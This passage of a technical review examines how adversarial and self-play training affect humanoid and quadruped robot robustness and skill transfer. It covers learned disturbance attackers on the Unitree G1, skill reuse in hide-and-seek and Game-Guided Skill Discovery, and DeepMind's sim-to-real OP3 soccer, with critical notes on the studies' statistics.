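Lee and colleagues also estimated the largest push at which each policy stayed up more than 80% of the time. It was 49.5 newton-seconds for the plain policy in the first row and 115.5 for the best one. These thresholds are approximate. The one for the joint-movement discriminator is 99, but its success rate at that push was only 73.4%. Lee and colleagues also pushed a real G1 by hand and showed its recoveries on video, but did not count successes.

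A robot training without an opponent can also learn several ways to recover from pushes. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a simulated H1-2, a larger Unitree humanoid, absorbed pushes of up to 100 newtons with its ankles. Between 100 and 200 newtons it moved its hips, between 200 and 300 it took a step, and above 300 it caught itself with its hands and then stood up again. The designers built ideas from classical balance control into the reward, so the robot did not discover this sequence from falls alone.

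### Chosen disturbances against random ones

Even if random pushes can teach balance, an opponent might teach it better because it can choose when to push. A good sumo player shoves when the other player has a foot in the air, and a random push rarely comes at that moment. Researchers can study this advantage without a second robot by training an attacker network that has no body, chooses the disturbances, and is rewarded when the robot falls.

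*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) describes an attacker that learned to make a simulated four-legged robot fall by applying forces to its body, at first only sideways pushes from one side. The researchers trained the robot further under these attacks, then attacked it again with pushes from both sides. This second test is useful because a robot that has practised against one attacker may be prepared only for what that attacker could do.

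For a direct comparison with random disturbances, the best evidence comes from Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*. They worked with the G1 and trained one policy to walk over rough ground and another to copy recorded human movements. Their attacker does not push the robot. It tampers with the robot's senses and motors, within narrow limits:

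- It can shift the readings of joint angles by up to 0.015 radians, a little under one degree, and add small errors to the readings of speed and tilt.
- For the walking policy, it can stretch or shrink the heights in the robot's map of the ground by 20% and move them by 2.5 centimetres.
- It can alter the motor commands slightly and change the motors' torque and stiffness by up to 5%.

The attacker also has an on/off switch, b_t, which is 1 when it disturbs the robot at step t and 0 when it does not. It learns to maximize

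E[Σ R_t] − λ Σ b_t

where R_t rewards falls, tilting, wobbling and vertical movement, and λ is a charge for each step of attack. Without the charge, the attacker could disturb the robot all the time at no cost. With it, an attack pays only when it is likely to do damage. When the robot walked from flat ground onto stairs, for instance, the attacks clustered around the change of terrain. The attacker can find such moments partly because it observes things hidden from the robot, such as the exact friction.

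The attacker learns for 100 rounds against a fixed robot policy, then the robot learns for 100 rounds against a fixed attacker, and the cycle repeats. Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting robot policy with one trained without disturbances and one trained under random disturbances within the same limits. The table shows how often each policy stayed upright in simulation, with the walking and copying tasks combined.

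| Disturbances in the test | Trained with none | Trained with random ones | Trained with the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Attacker | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |

The bottom row favours the attacker-trained policy, the only one that had practised against such an attacker. It does show that random training can leave serious weaknesses, since tiny errors at the right moments made the robot fall every time. The top row is a better test of general robustness because the randomly trained policy had the advantage of familiar conditions there. The attacker-trained policy still came out 3 points ahead, but that lead is small given that the two rates have standard deviations of 5.7 and 2.1 points.

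The lead was much larger on the real robot. Zhang and colleagues had the G1 walk over five kinds of ground, with five groups of ten trials on each.

| Ground | Trained with random disturbances | Trained with the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

The average rises by 25 percentage points, from 65% to 90%. Zhang and colleagues call this a 40% improvement, which is about right relative to the 65%. With 50 trials, every rate should be an even percentage, but half of the rates in the table are odd, so either the rates or the number of trials must be inexact. The gaps of 36 and 37 points on slopes and stairs are still too large for rounding to explain. In a separate test, where the robot copied a 120-second dance, the attacker-trained policy finished it, while the randomly trained one lost its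 balance after 65 seconds.

Training against a learned attacker does not always work better than training with random disturbances, however. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies against an attacker that never switched off. As they widened the limits on its disturbances, these policies got worse at moving over undisturbed ground, and they declined more than policies trained with random disturbances, probably because a robot under constant attack learns to move too cautiously. The penalty for attacking, λ, also has to be about right. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 made the robot more robust, but at 10 the attacker acted so seldom that much of the benefit disappeared.

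This is good evidence that well-timed disturbances can work better than random ones, both on hardware and in simulation. It applies to sumo only by analogy, because the G1 in this study trained with faulty readings and slightly wrong motor torques, and Zhang and colleagues tested its footing, not its resistance to a shove.

*HAFO* (2025), another study of the G1, is nearer to sumo in that respect. The researchers pushed the robot in eight horizontal directions, using both constant forces and forces that lasted one second, and increased them until it lost its balance. The full method, which combined adversarial training of the upper body with gradually rising forces, withstood stronger pushes in most directions than a version without the force training. But only the full method had practised under such forces, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from choosing the pushes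 well and how much came from training with pushes at all.

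## Reusing game-learned movements for mazes and object pushing

The sumo humanoid only had to keep doing what it did in the ring to stay upright in simulated wind. But to get through a maze or push a box to a chosen spot, the robot has to use its movements in a new order and for a new purpose. Researchers at OpenAI ran a similar test in 2019 of whether agents that had learned to play hide-and-seek were any better at other tasks.

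### Hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, built a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps, where one to three hiders played against one to three seekers. At each step, the hiders earn 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Neither team is rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps, but after about 25 million matches the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking the boxes in place. About 75 million matches later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the shelters, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first.

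The agents have much simpler bodies than an ant or a humanoid. Each is a sphere that can move in any direction, turn, grab the nearest object and lock it. It has no legs to coordinate and cannot fall over, so anything it carries over to a new task concerns objects, navigation or memory.

Baker and colleagues gave agents trained on hide-and-seek five new tasks to do alone. They compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents pretrained on a curiosity reward, a bonus for reaching situations they had rarely been in. In four of the tasks, all the agents trained further. In the fifth, a counting task, they froze the policy and trained only a small new network to read the answer from the policy's memory. The tests therefore measure whether hide-and-seek gives agents a head start, which is a weaker requirement than zero-shot transfer.

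| Task | What the agent has to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to cross walls | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
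| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
| Shelter Construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

Shelter Construction is the surprise, since the hiders had already spent hundreds of millions of matches building shelters.

Baker and colleagues also tested versions of the agents saved at six stages of hide-and-seek training. In Lock and Return, performance rose with every stage, and the last version did 20% better than the first. The stage made little difference in the two building tasks, where an agent that had learned only to run and chase did about as well as one that could build a fort.

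Their explanation is that the skills are "entangled" in the network, so the ability to move a box into place is mixed up with everything else about hiding and further training cannot easily separate it. They conjecture that the three gains came from reusing the network's internal description of objects and rooms, and that the other two tasks would have required reusing the skills themselves. The results from the six stages fit this explanation, though no experiment tested it directly. The shelter result may also have a simpler explanation. That task gives a reward at every step, and agents starting from scratch reached the same final score, so perhaps there was little room for improvement.

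Changes within the game caused fewer problems. Without further training, the hiders' reward fell only gradually as the number of hiders increased from at most three to as many as six, or the number of ramps from two to four.

### Splitting the controller in two

If skills are hard to extract from a single network, a designer can put them in a separate one from the start. Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2016) had already done this without an opponent in *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers*. Their low-level network received only proprioception and a control signal. A high-level network received all the inputs, including the position of a target, and updated the control signal every ten steps. The researchers trained the pair to move to random targets, then discarded the high-level network, froze the low-level one, and trained a new high-level network for each new task.

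With this method, a simulated swimming snake learned to look for a target it could detect only when roughly facing it, and to swim through a canyon using a camera. A single network trained from scratch learned neither task.

The difference comes from how the snake explores. Both tasks gave a reward only for reaching the goal, so the snake had to get there by accident before it could learn anything. Random commands sent straight to the motors barely moved it, but random signals sent to the trained low-level network made it swim along smooth, winding paths, which were far more likely to reach a goal by chance.

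A low-level controller can thus be reusable even if its training involved no competition. When a controller trained in a fighting game is also reusable, this may be due in large part to the layered design.

### How Game-Guided Skill Discovery works

In September 2026, Rho and colleagues combined the layered design with self-play in a method they call Game-Guided Skill Discovery. Both levels learn during the matches, so the movements themselves come out of the game, unlike those of Yin and colleagues' boxers, which came from motion capture. Training repeats these steps:

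1. The program draws an opponent from the pool and freezes it for the match.
2. The high-level policy observes the whole game and picks a skill code z, one of five for the ants and one of six for the boxing G1.
3. For the next ten steps, the low-level policy turns z and its own proprioception into motor commands. Then the high-level policy picks again.
4. A third network, the discriminator, looks at the robot's posture and movement and guesses which skill is active.
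5. PPO updates the two policies separately, each with its own reward.

In ant sumo, the full observation is a list of 91 numbers, including the opponent's joints and the distances to the four edges. The low-level policy receives 35 of these, all describing the ant's own body. In boxing, the full observation has 194 numbers, and the low-level policy receives 86. Ten time steps last a sixth of a second for an ant and a third of a second for a G1.

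The two rewards are

r_high = r_game

r_low = r_game + λ log q(z | s_proprio)

where r_game is the reward from the game and q(z | s_proprio) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the skill actually in use. The weight λ is 0.02 for the sumo ants and 0.05 for the boxers. The second term in r_low is the *mutual-information* reward. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in this case how much the robot's body reveals about the skill code.

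If the discriminator cannot tell the five ant skills apart, it gives each a probability of 1/5. The logarithm of 1/5 is −1.61, so the low-level policy loses 0.032 points at every step. If the discriminator is certain and correct, the logarithm is zero and the policy loses nothing. Over a full ten-second match of 600 steps, recognizable skills are therefore worth about 19 points before discounting, nearly as much as the 20 points for a win.

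Without this term, all five codes could produce the same movement. Rho and colleagues also give the high-level policy a bonus for varied choices, to stop it from relying on only one or two skills.

The mutual-information reward depends on how reliably the discriminator can detect a skill, not on how useful the skill is, so a small twitch can bring as much reward as a charge. Rho and colleagues therefore argue that the game determines which movements the robot discovers, and that this reward mainly assigns them to different codes. They compared their skills with those from three methods for finding distinct skills without a game. They used an AI model to describe a video of each skill in words and a program to measure how much the descriptions differed, with a score of zero for any pair that included a meaningless movement. The game-trained skills scored about twice as high as the best alternative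 for the ant and the G1. This supports their argument with respect to recognizable movements, but the score does not measure how well the skills work on another task.

### What hiding the opponent guarantees

The low-level policy, π_low(a | s_proprio, z), depends only on the ant's own body state and the skill code z. If the ant has the same posture, speed and skill code at two moments, the probability of each motor command is the same, even if the opponent is right in front of it at one moment and the ring is empty at the other. Any decision based on the opponent's position therefore has to pass through z. A choice among five skills carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and the high-level policy makes six such choices a second.

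The design therefore puts movement and strategy in separate networks, so nobody has to work out afterwards which part of a large network does what. The controller that remains after the high-level policy is removed has no opponent inputs. It therefore cannot contain a tactic that depends on observing the opponent, and no inputs have to be filled with zeros as they were in the wind test.

The separation has limits, though. The low-level policy doesn't observe the opponent, but it does observe the ant's tilt and joint speeds, which change when the ant is shoved, so it may have learned reflexes for shoves. The fight also shapes its movements during training, both through the game score in its reward and through PPO's value network, which observes the opponent and estimates how well the match is going. If crouching low helps the ant win sumo matches, it will probably crouch in a maze too.

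What a designer hides also affects which movements the robot learns. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) demonstrates this with a simulated ant that has to push a box to one goal and then walk to another. The ant's main policy had access to everything. A second network, called a prior, learned to predict the main policy's actions from only some of its inputs, and the main policy paid a penalty for departing from those predictions. When the researchers let the prior control the ant by itself, its behaviour depended on what it could observe:

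- With proprioception alone, the ant wandered about with no particular aim.
- With the position of the box as well, it moved the box around.
- With the positions of the goals instead of the box, it walked towards the goals.

The main policy learned fastest with the prior that could observe the box, but the researchers point out that this prior could be a poor choice for a new task in which touching the box is harmful. Hiding the opponent from a sumo ant involves a similar trade-off, favouring general movements such as turning and charging, which suit a maze, over precise ones such as hooking an opponent's leg, which would help only in another fight.

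*Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise reports that the choice of inputs strongly affects which skills an agent learns and how well they transfer. Designers had usually chosen the inputs by intuition, and the study proposes learning the choice from data.

### People at the controls

For the transfer test, Rho and colleagues replaced the high-level policy with human players and left the low-level policy unchanged after training. The players watched the robot from above and switched between skills in real time by pressing buttons, one for each skill.

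Five people took part, two of them authors of the study. They read brief tips, practised for up to five minutes, and made five attempts at each task, for a total of 25 attempts per task.

| Task | Game in which the robot learned its skills | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Ant goes through a maze | Ant sumo | 82.7 s |
| Ant pushes a cube | Ant sumo | 62.2 s |
| G1 goes through a maze | G1 boxing | 22.0 s |

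The success rate was at least 84% on every task, or at least 21 of the 25 attempts.

In the maze test, the robots had a new goal and no opponent, and they could bump into walls, which the training arenas did not have. The test also ran in MuJoCo, whereas the robots had trained in Isaac Lab. Since the robots still succeeded in most attempts, their movements cannot have depended heavily on an opponent or on the quirks of one simulator.

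But the human players make the change of simulator look easier than it was. If an ant drifts left because MuJoCo computes friction differently, the player notices and steers it back, whereas a frozen high-level policy might not. The players also supplied all the strategy, including the route through the maze and the side from which to push the cube. The test shows that the skills are good enough for a person to steer with, but not whether a computer could learn to solve the same mazes with them. Rho and colleagues could have tested this by training a new high-level policy for each task, as Heess and colleagues did.

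Another experiment in the same study suggests that choosing skills well matters. Four people played five games each of ant sumo against the fully trained agent and won two of the 20. If they were using the same five skills as the agent, as the design of the system implies, the agent beat them by choosing skills better or faster. Much of what it had learned about winning would then be in the high-level policy, which Rho and colleagues removed for the mazes.

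A button's effect can also depend on which skill the robot was using before. When the boxing G1 switches from skill 5 to skill 2, it leans back, which helps it evade or absorb a punch. When it switches from 2 to 5, it throws its weight forward into a hard punch. Six buttons can therefore produce more than six movements, but a player has to learn the combinations. Rho and colleagues warn that too many of them would make the robot difficult to control.

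The test cannot show how much the competition contributed, because Rho and colleagues did not try the three alternative methods in the mazes and so had no baseline for the game-trained skills. A good baseline would be a low-level policy with the same inputs and number of skills, trained by walking to random targets. If the same people could steer a robot with that policy through the maze just as quickly, self-play would have added little to the robot's ability to get around.

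The range of skills also depends on the game. For example, Rho and colleagues expect that boxing would not teach a G1 to handle objects with its fingers. They tested only in simulation, so their results provide no direct evidence about real robots.

### Pushing opponents and pushing blocks

A sumo ant spends its training pushing a heavy, ant-shaped object towards the edge of a ring. Rho and colleagues describe the cube task as object manipulation, which their training games did not include, but this is true only in a narrow sense. The sumo reward directly encourages pushing, giving the ant 2 points for every metre it closes on its opponent and 2 for every metre the opponent moves closer to the nearest edge. The arena is 8 metres wide, so pushing an opponent out from the centre earns 8 points on top of the 20 for winning.

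Cube pushing is the closest of the three tasks to what the ant had practised. The result is good evidence that a shove learned on an opponent also works on a passive object, but it doesn't show whether the ant would have learned to shove if it had been rewarded only for winning.

In one variant of hide-and-seek, agents learned to push opponents without being rewarded for pushing. Baker and colleagues scattered food around an arena and based both teams' scores on how much of it the seekers collected, apart from a penalty that kept the hiders away from the walls. The seekers could not move during the first half of the match. The hiders used that time to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes, although Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. A seeker that cannot move is physically much like a box, and the hiders moved both into position.

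HARL-A, the set of robot contests from Peterson and colleagues, goes in the opposite direction, from objects to opponents. A later account of the project, Peterson, Allred and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Scalable Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in IsaacLab*, gives the reward for each stage of the sumo training. Once a four-legged robot can walk to a target, it practises pushing a block out of the ring. At each step it receives

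R = [tanh(r / r_max) + 1 − tanh(d / r_max)] Δt + T + δ (B − X)

where r is the distance of the block from the centre, d is the distance between the robot and the block, r_max is the radius of the ring and Δt is the length of a step. B is 1 if the block has left the ring and X is 1 if the robot has. The weight δ sets the size of that final bonus or penalty.

A robot right beside the block earns about 1 point per second when the block is in the centre and 1.76 when the block is at the edge, so the reward rises as the robot pushes it outward. The robot could keep collecting 1.76 points per second by stopping just short of the edge, so a fixed penalty at every step, T, encourages it to finish the task.

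In the next stage, other robots replace the block and the guidance disappears. Team i, playing against team j, receives

R_i = κ τ (L_j − L_i − φ)

Here L is 1 for a team if any of its robots has left the ring, and κ sets the size of the reward. The factor τ is 0 if both teams go out at the same moment and 1 otherwise, and φ is 1 if time runs out. A team gains κ for forcing an opponent out and loses κ for going out. By this formula, each team also loses κ if time runs out, although Peterson and colleagues describe a timeout as worth nothing. A robot that keeps pushing at this stage does so because it learned to earlier or because pushing wins matches.

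Rho's ants learned sumo before pushing a cube, while Peterson's robots learned to push a block before learning sumo. Rho's test of transfer is stronger because the ants pushed the cube with a frozen low-level policy. The HARL-A robots kept training after the block was removed, and Peterson and colleagues do not report what happens to robots that skip the block stage. Starting with block pushing reflects a sensible belief that it helps with sumo, but the experiments do not measure how much.

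Peterson and colleagues also measured the effect of filling unused inputs with zeros. In one test, 50 of these inputs slowed early learning, but the robot did not have to start again when the task changed.

Peterson and colleagues measured progress by having trained robots play against their own starting versions, with 1,000 copies of the game for each comparison. The trained robots won more often as training went on, except when trained rovers faced untrained four-legged robots. The paper does not make clear whether the starting versions had already been through the block stage. If they had, the robots learned something from the matches that they had not learned from the block.

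The robots' tactics of attacking legs and dragging opponents support the same conclusion, since a block has no legs to pull away and the robots had practised pushing the block, not dragging it. These tactics depended on the random starting values, so a different training run might have produced robots that mostly pushed.

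## From simulated soccer to real bipedal robots

The experiments described so far, with their mazes, blocks and sumo rings, took place only in simulation. Haarnoja and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy in simulated one-against-one soccer matches and then ran it on physical humanoid robots. The robot they used, the Robotis OP3, is a low-cost humanoid that is 51 cm tall, weighs 3.5 kg and has 20 motors.

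Forty times a second, the policy receives the robot's recent joint angles, its motion sensor readings, and the positions and velocities of the ball and the opponent, and outputs a target angle for each joint. On the real pitch, 14 cameras around the edge supply the positions. Because the policy doesn't observe the opponent's joints, as the sumo humanoids of Bansal and colleagues did, it can respond to where the opponent is going but not to a raised leg.

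### Two skills learned without a rival

The full game was too hard to learn from scratch. When Haarnoja and colleagues rewarded only goals, the simulated robots rolled along the ground to the ball and knocked it in with a leg. With added shaping rewards and a penalty for lying down, the robots got up but then stood still. The researchers therefore trained two separate skills before any matches.

The OP3's manufacturer supplies a scripted routine for getting the robot up from its front or back, and the researchers took three key poses from each version to train this skill. The simulated robot started on the ground and received a new target pose, somewhere between the key poses, every 1.5 seconds on average. Its reward depended on how closely its joint angles and torso tilt matched the target. After training, the robot gets up when the target is fixed at the last pose, which is standing.

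To learn to score, the robot trained against an untrained opponent that fell over almost at once and stayed down. It earned 1000 points for a goal, plus a small reward at every step for forward speed and for moving towards the ball. Robots trained without the reward for forward speed never learned to score.

| Training | Opponent | Time steps | Simulated time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
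| Getting up | None | 240 million | 70 days | 14 hours |
| Scoring | Untrained, on the ground | 2 billion | 580 days | 158 hours |
| Full game | Mostly earlier copies of the agent | 900 million | 262 days | 68 hours |

The full game took up only 29% of the training time steps, and the robot had learned most of its walking, kicking and getting up before that stage. Even learning to kick a moving ball did not require a capable opponent. The researchers noticed that scoring policies got better at it with longer training, although the other robot was still on the floor.

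### Merging the skills and adding an opponent

The next step was to combine both skills in a single policy, through a technique called distillation, in which one network learns to imitate others. In each state, the new policy π learns to maximize

(1 − λ) E[Q(s, a)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_skill)

Here Q(s, a) is the predicted total reward after taking action a in state s, and E is the average over the actions π might choose. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy differs from the skill, and is zero when the two have identical action probabilities. The skill π_skill is the scoring policy when the robot is upright and the get-up policy when it is not.

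The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much imitation counts. Each skill has its own λ, which training adjusts to reduce

λ (E[Q(s, a)] − Q_skill)

where Q_skill is a threshold chosen in advance. While the predicted reward is below the threshold, the bracket is negative, so a larger λ makes the product smaller. λ climbs towards 1, and the policy simply copies the skill. Once the predicted reward exceeds the threshold, λ falls to 0 and the policy learns from the game's reward alone.

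The new policy is therefore free to change the movements it began with, and Haarnoja and colleagues report that it refined them and learned smooth transitions between them. Some movements changed less than others. In a plot of joint angles during matches, getting up followed much the same path each time, and the researchers suggest that the early imitation may be the reason. The real robot's quick way of getting up is probably a refined version of a routine that engineers wrote by hand.

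In this stage, the agent's opponents were the untrained agent and the first quarter of the policies saved so far. After 100 saved versions, for example, it would play against versions 1 to 25. Bansal and colleagues had got their best sumo humanoids by drawing opponents from the most recent half of the history, but here using all saved versions made learning unstable. The finished soccer agent had therefore never trained against an equal, only against much earlier versions of itself.

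### Getting the policy ready for hardware

Because the transfer was zero-shot, everything that helped the policy cope with hardware had to happen in the simulator, starting with the motors. Haarnoja and colleagues attached a known load to one motor, swung it back and forth at different frequencies, and adjusted the simulated motor until its movements matched. This process, called actuator identification, gave five values:

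- damping of 1.084 N·m per rad/s
- armature, the effective inertia of the motor's moving parts, of 0.045 kg·m²
- friction of 0.03
- maximum torque of 4.1 N·m
- a gain of 21.1, which sets how strongly the motor pulls towards its target angle.

The model was still only approximate, because the real motors control voltage while the simulated ones control torque. It was good enough because the policy only set target joint angles, and the motor controller made the fast corrections. When the policy commanded the motors' current directly, the sim-to-real gap was so large that zero-shot transfer failed.

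They covered some of the remaining errors with domain randomization. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew new values for

- floor friction, between 0.5 and 1.0
- the zero point of each joint, off by up to 2.9 degrees
- the motion sensor's mounting, off by up to 2 degrees and 5 mm
- an extra mass of up to 0.5 kg, a seventh of the robot's weight, attached somewhere on the torso
- the delay before an observation reached the policy, from 10 to 50 milliseconds.

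They kept this list short on purpose, because a policy that has to cope with too much variation becomes cautious and slow.

The simulator also pushed the robot every 1 to 3 seconds, at a random point on its torso, for 0.05 to 0.15 seconds. The paper gives the strength as 5 to 15 newton-metres, a unit of torque rather than force. If the intended unit was newtons, the hardest and longest push would change the robot's speed by about 0.64 metres per second, slightly more than its walking speed. That is small compared with the pushes Lee and colleagues used on a simulated G1, but the OP3 received one every few steps throughout its training.

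Without randomization and pushes, the real robots fell every one or two steps and could not score. This is the clearest evidence in the study about what makes the policy work on hardware. But the researchers removed both together, so the result does not separate the effect of the pushes from that of the varied friction, mass and delay. They also don't report the number of trials, though such frequent falls make the overall effect hard to doubt.

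Two more reward terms discouraged behavior that worked in simulation but failed on the real robots. Hard steps and kicks broke the gears in the robots' knees, so the researchers added a penalty for high knee torque. Training to score had also led the simulated robots to lean forward as they walked, which made them faster, but real robots that did this often lost their balance and fell forward. A small reward for staying within 11.5 degrees of upright, which shrank to zero at about 23 degrees, corrected the lean.

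The commands to the motors also passed through a filter:

u_t = 0.8 u_{t−1} + 0.2 a_t

where a_t is the policy's output and u_t is what the motor controller receives. A sudden change in the output takes effect gradually, reaching 67% after five steps, or an eighth of a second. This removes the rapid jitter that a simulated motor can follow but a real one cannot.

The real robots needed regular maintenance because their hip joints worked loose, and without it their performance declined quickly. The policy was also very sensitive to the battery's charge because the simulated motors always delivered the requested torque. As a result, a real robot could play for only 5 to 10 minutes before recharging.

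### A penalty for walking into the opponent

Haarnoja and colleagues trained these robots not to shove, so the robots' play shouldn't be taken as evidence about shoving. To discourage fouls, they used an interference penalty. Whenever a robot was within 1 metre of its opponent, it lost points equal to the cosine of the angle between its direction of movement and the direction to the opponent.

A robot walking straight at a nearby opponent has a cosine of 1 and loses 1 point per step, or 40 points per second, while one walking past at a right angle loses nothing. Running to the ball at half a metre per second earns only 0.075 points per step from the two speed rewards, so the penalty for a step straight towards the opponent is about 13 times the reward for a step towards the ball at that speed.

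Contact could still be worthwhile despite the penalty. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a robot loses about 33 points by walking straight at the opponent for a second, and a goal at the end of that second is worth about 669. Barging through would therefore increase the robot's total reward if it reliably led to a quick goal. But a robot has to try this tactic by chance before it can learn it, and most early collisions would bring only the penalty and perhaps a fall. The penalty also applied while the robot learned to score, so it had 2 billion steps of practice at avoiding an opponent lying on the floor before it faced one that could stand.

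On the real pitch, the robots blocked shots and shielded the ball with their bodies, which the reward did not forbid. They did not shove, but this isn't evidence about whether shoving would transfer, because they had hardly shoved in simulation. The penalty also makes it harder to interpret the set pieces in which the robot walks around an opponent, since a detour keeps the penalty low whether or not it helps the robot win.

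### Results in simulation and on the pitch

Haarnoja and colleagues measured four movements ten times each and repeated the get-up-and-shoot set piece 50 times in the simulator and 50 times on the real pitch, from the same starting positions.

| Measure | Scripted controller, real robot | Learned policy, simulation | Learned policy, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.51 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
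| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 3.19 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.73 s | 0.93 s |
| Ball speed after a standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.12 m/s | 2.02 m/s |
| Goals in 50 attempts | Not tested | 35 | 29 |

The real robot walked faster than the simulated one, and this is the only difference between them that clearly exceeds chance variation. The real robot also turned more slowly and took longer to get up, but with ten trials each, these differences are about one and a half times their standard errors, so they could be due to chance.

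The scoring rates, 70% in simulation and 58% on the pitch, differ by 12 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 50 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 50) ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 points. A gap of this size or larger would turn up about one time in five even if the true rates were equal. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7 points in favour of the real robot to 31 points in favour of the simulated one. The experiment therefore does not establish that scoring got worse on hardware, and it does not rule out a large drop either. To detect a true gap of 12 points four times out of five, the researchers would have needed about 250 attempts in each setting.

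Any loss in performance between simulation and the real robot probably came late in the attempt. The real robot got up and kicked the ball in all 50 attempts, and it first touched the ball after 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.6 in simulation. Any later failures had more to do with where the ball went than with the robot's balance.

### Scripted baselines and the self-play ablation

The study's main results are larger than any of these gaps. On the real robot, the learned policy walked 181% faster than the scripted controllers, turned 302% faster and took 63% less time to get up. With a run-up, its kicks were 34% faster. The scripted controllers were routines supplied for the OP3, which play back a fixed pattern of movement and don't correct it if the robot begins to tip. The researchers tuned the scripted walk and turn on a real robot, but these baselines were still much more conservative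 than the learned policy, which traded some stability for speed. It fell in 3 of 13 turning trials, which the researchers left out of the average, while the scripted controller stayed up in all ten of its trials.

None of these gains can be credited to competition, because the comparison changes almost everything at once. Haarnoja and colleagues could have made a fairer comparison by timing the scoring skill on the same robot. That skill had trained with a fallen opponent and could already walk, turn and kick. If it had moved as fast as the final policy, playing matches would have added nothing to these movements.

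They did test the value of self-play itself, in simulation. At regular intervals during training, each policy played 100 matches against each of six fixed opponents, one of which was the final agent from the full method. Each version of the training had five runs:

- The full method, with opponents from the first quarter of saved policies, did best.
- Training directly against the six test opponents did slightly worse, even though those agents had practised for exactly this test.
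- Self-play against all saved policies was less stable and ended up clearly worse.
- Without the two skills and the shaping rewards, the robots never learned to get up and scored by rolling.

This is good evidence that a well-chosen pool of an agent's past versions is at least as useful as a small set of ready-made opponents. It does not show how an agent would have done without live opponents, because every agent that kept the skills also played against live opponents. The researchers measured the share of matches won, so the result leaves open whether self-play improved the agents' walking. They did not test the alternative training methods on real robots, so the result is not evidence about which method transfers best.

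### Playing from a head camera

The earlier OP3 setup needed 14 cameras around the pitch, so the robot could not play anywhere else. In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) trained the same robot to play using only its own sensors and a webcam in its head. They kept the two-stage training and the rewards, including the interference penalty. The robot again trained against learned opponents, taken from the first quarter of the saved policies.

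The policy received images of 40 by 30 pixels, and a memory network kept track of what had gone out of view. To make the simulated images realistic, the researchers took 250 to 300 photographs of the laboratory and trained a neural radiance field, a network that can render a scene from any viewpoint. They drew the ball and the opponent on top. They applied domain randomization to the images by making four such models with different lighting and furniture, switching between them at random, and varying the colour and contrast.

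The robots learned to turn and scan for the ball and to follow it with their heads, although the reward had no term for looking. A small network trained to decode the policy's memory could roughly locate the ball after it had rolled out of view, both in simulation and in a recording from the real robot.

Scoring dropped much more in the move to hardware. The vision policy scored in 86% of 250 simulated attempts but only 40% of 20 real ones. The 46-point difference has a standard error of about 11, so it is far too large to be chance. In the earlier project, a first camera-based version showed the same pattern, scoring ten goals from ten simulated penalties and six from ten real ones, with three of the misses hitting the post. Tirumala and colleagues point to motion blur and changes in lighting, in addition to the sensor noise and battery problems that had affected the robots before. The floor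 was also slightly uneven.

They compare the 40% with the 58% achieved by the policy that received exact positions. With 20 and 50 attempts respectively, this difference could be due to chance, and the robots with the camera had 12 seconds per attempt, while the earlier ones had 10. It is therefore uncertain how much relying on vision lowers performance on real robots, but performance does drop between simulation and real robots.

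Tirumala and colleagues also conclude that playing from a camera reduces agility only slightly, since their policy walked at 0.52 metres per second and kicked the ball at 1.95 metres per second in simulation. The learned policy outperformed the scripted controllers in the same comparison, but the scripted controllers' figures match those from the real OP3 in the earlier study, so the comparison seems to mix results from simulated and physical robots.

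### Later robots that trained against opponents

More recent soccer projects have mostly used self-play to train high-level decisions instead of joint control. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the four-legged Unitree Go1 to walk, dribble and kick in three separate runs. They then trained a high-level policy, the only part that learned in matches, to pick a skill and one of eight directions five times a second.

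The attackers first trained against defenders that acted at random or followed a hand-written rule to walk towards the ball. When the attackers' score (the share of wins plus half the share of draws) reached a threshold, the program added their policy to a pool and trained the defenders against that pool. The two sides kept taking turns training.

The layers greatly improved learning. Against a motionless opponent, the layered system won 98.3% of 1000 simulated matches, compared with 37.5% for a single network trained for the whole task. But the skills depended somewhat on familiar situations. Two attackers beat one ball-chasing defender in 89.2% of matches from the usual starting positions, but in 68.9% when they started from a wider area.

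Su and colleagues discouraged contact even more firmly than Haarnoja's team. A robot lost points for being too close to another one, and a hand-written rule cancelled any walking command that would cause a collision. The rule also applied to the real robots, so deliberate collisions between them were very unlikely. In a simulated match, however, an attacker still obstructed a defender by stepping into its path so that the attacker's teammate could get behind and pass the ball forward. The researchers had not rewarded teamwork directly, but they penalized a team whenever an opponent was near the ball, which created an incentive to keep defenders away.

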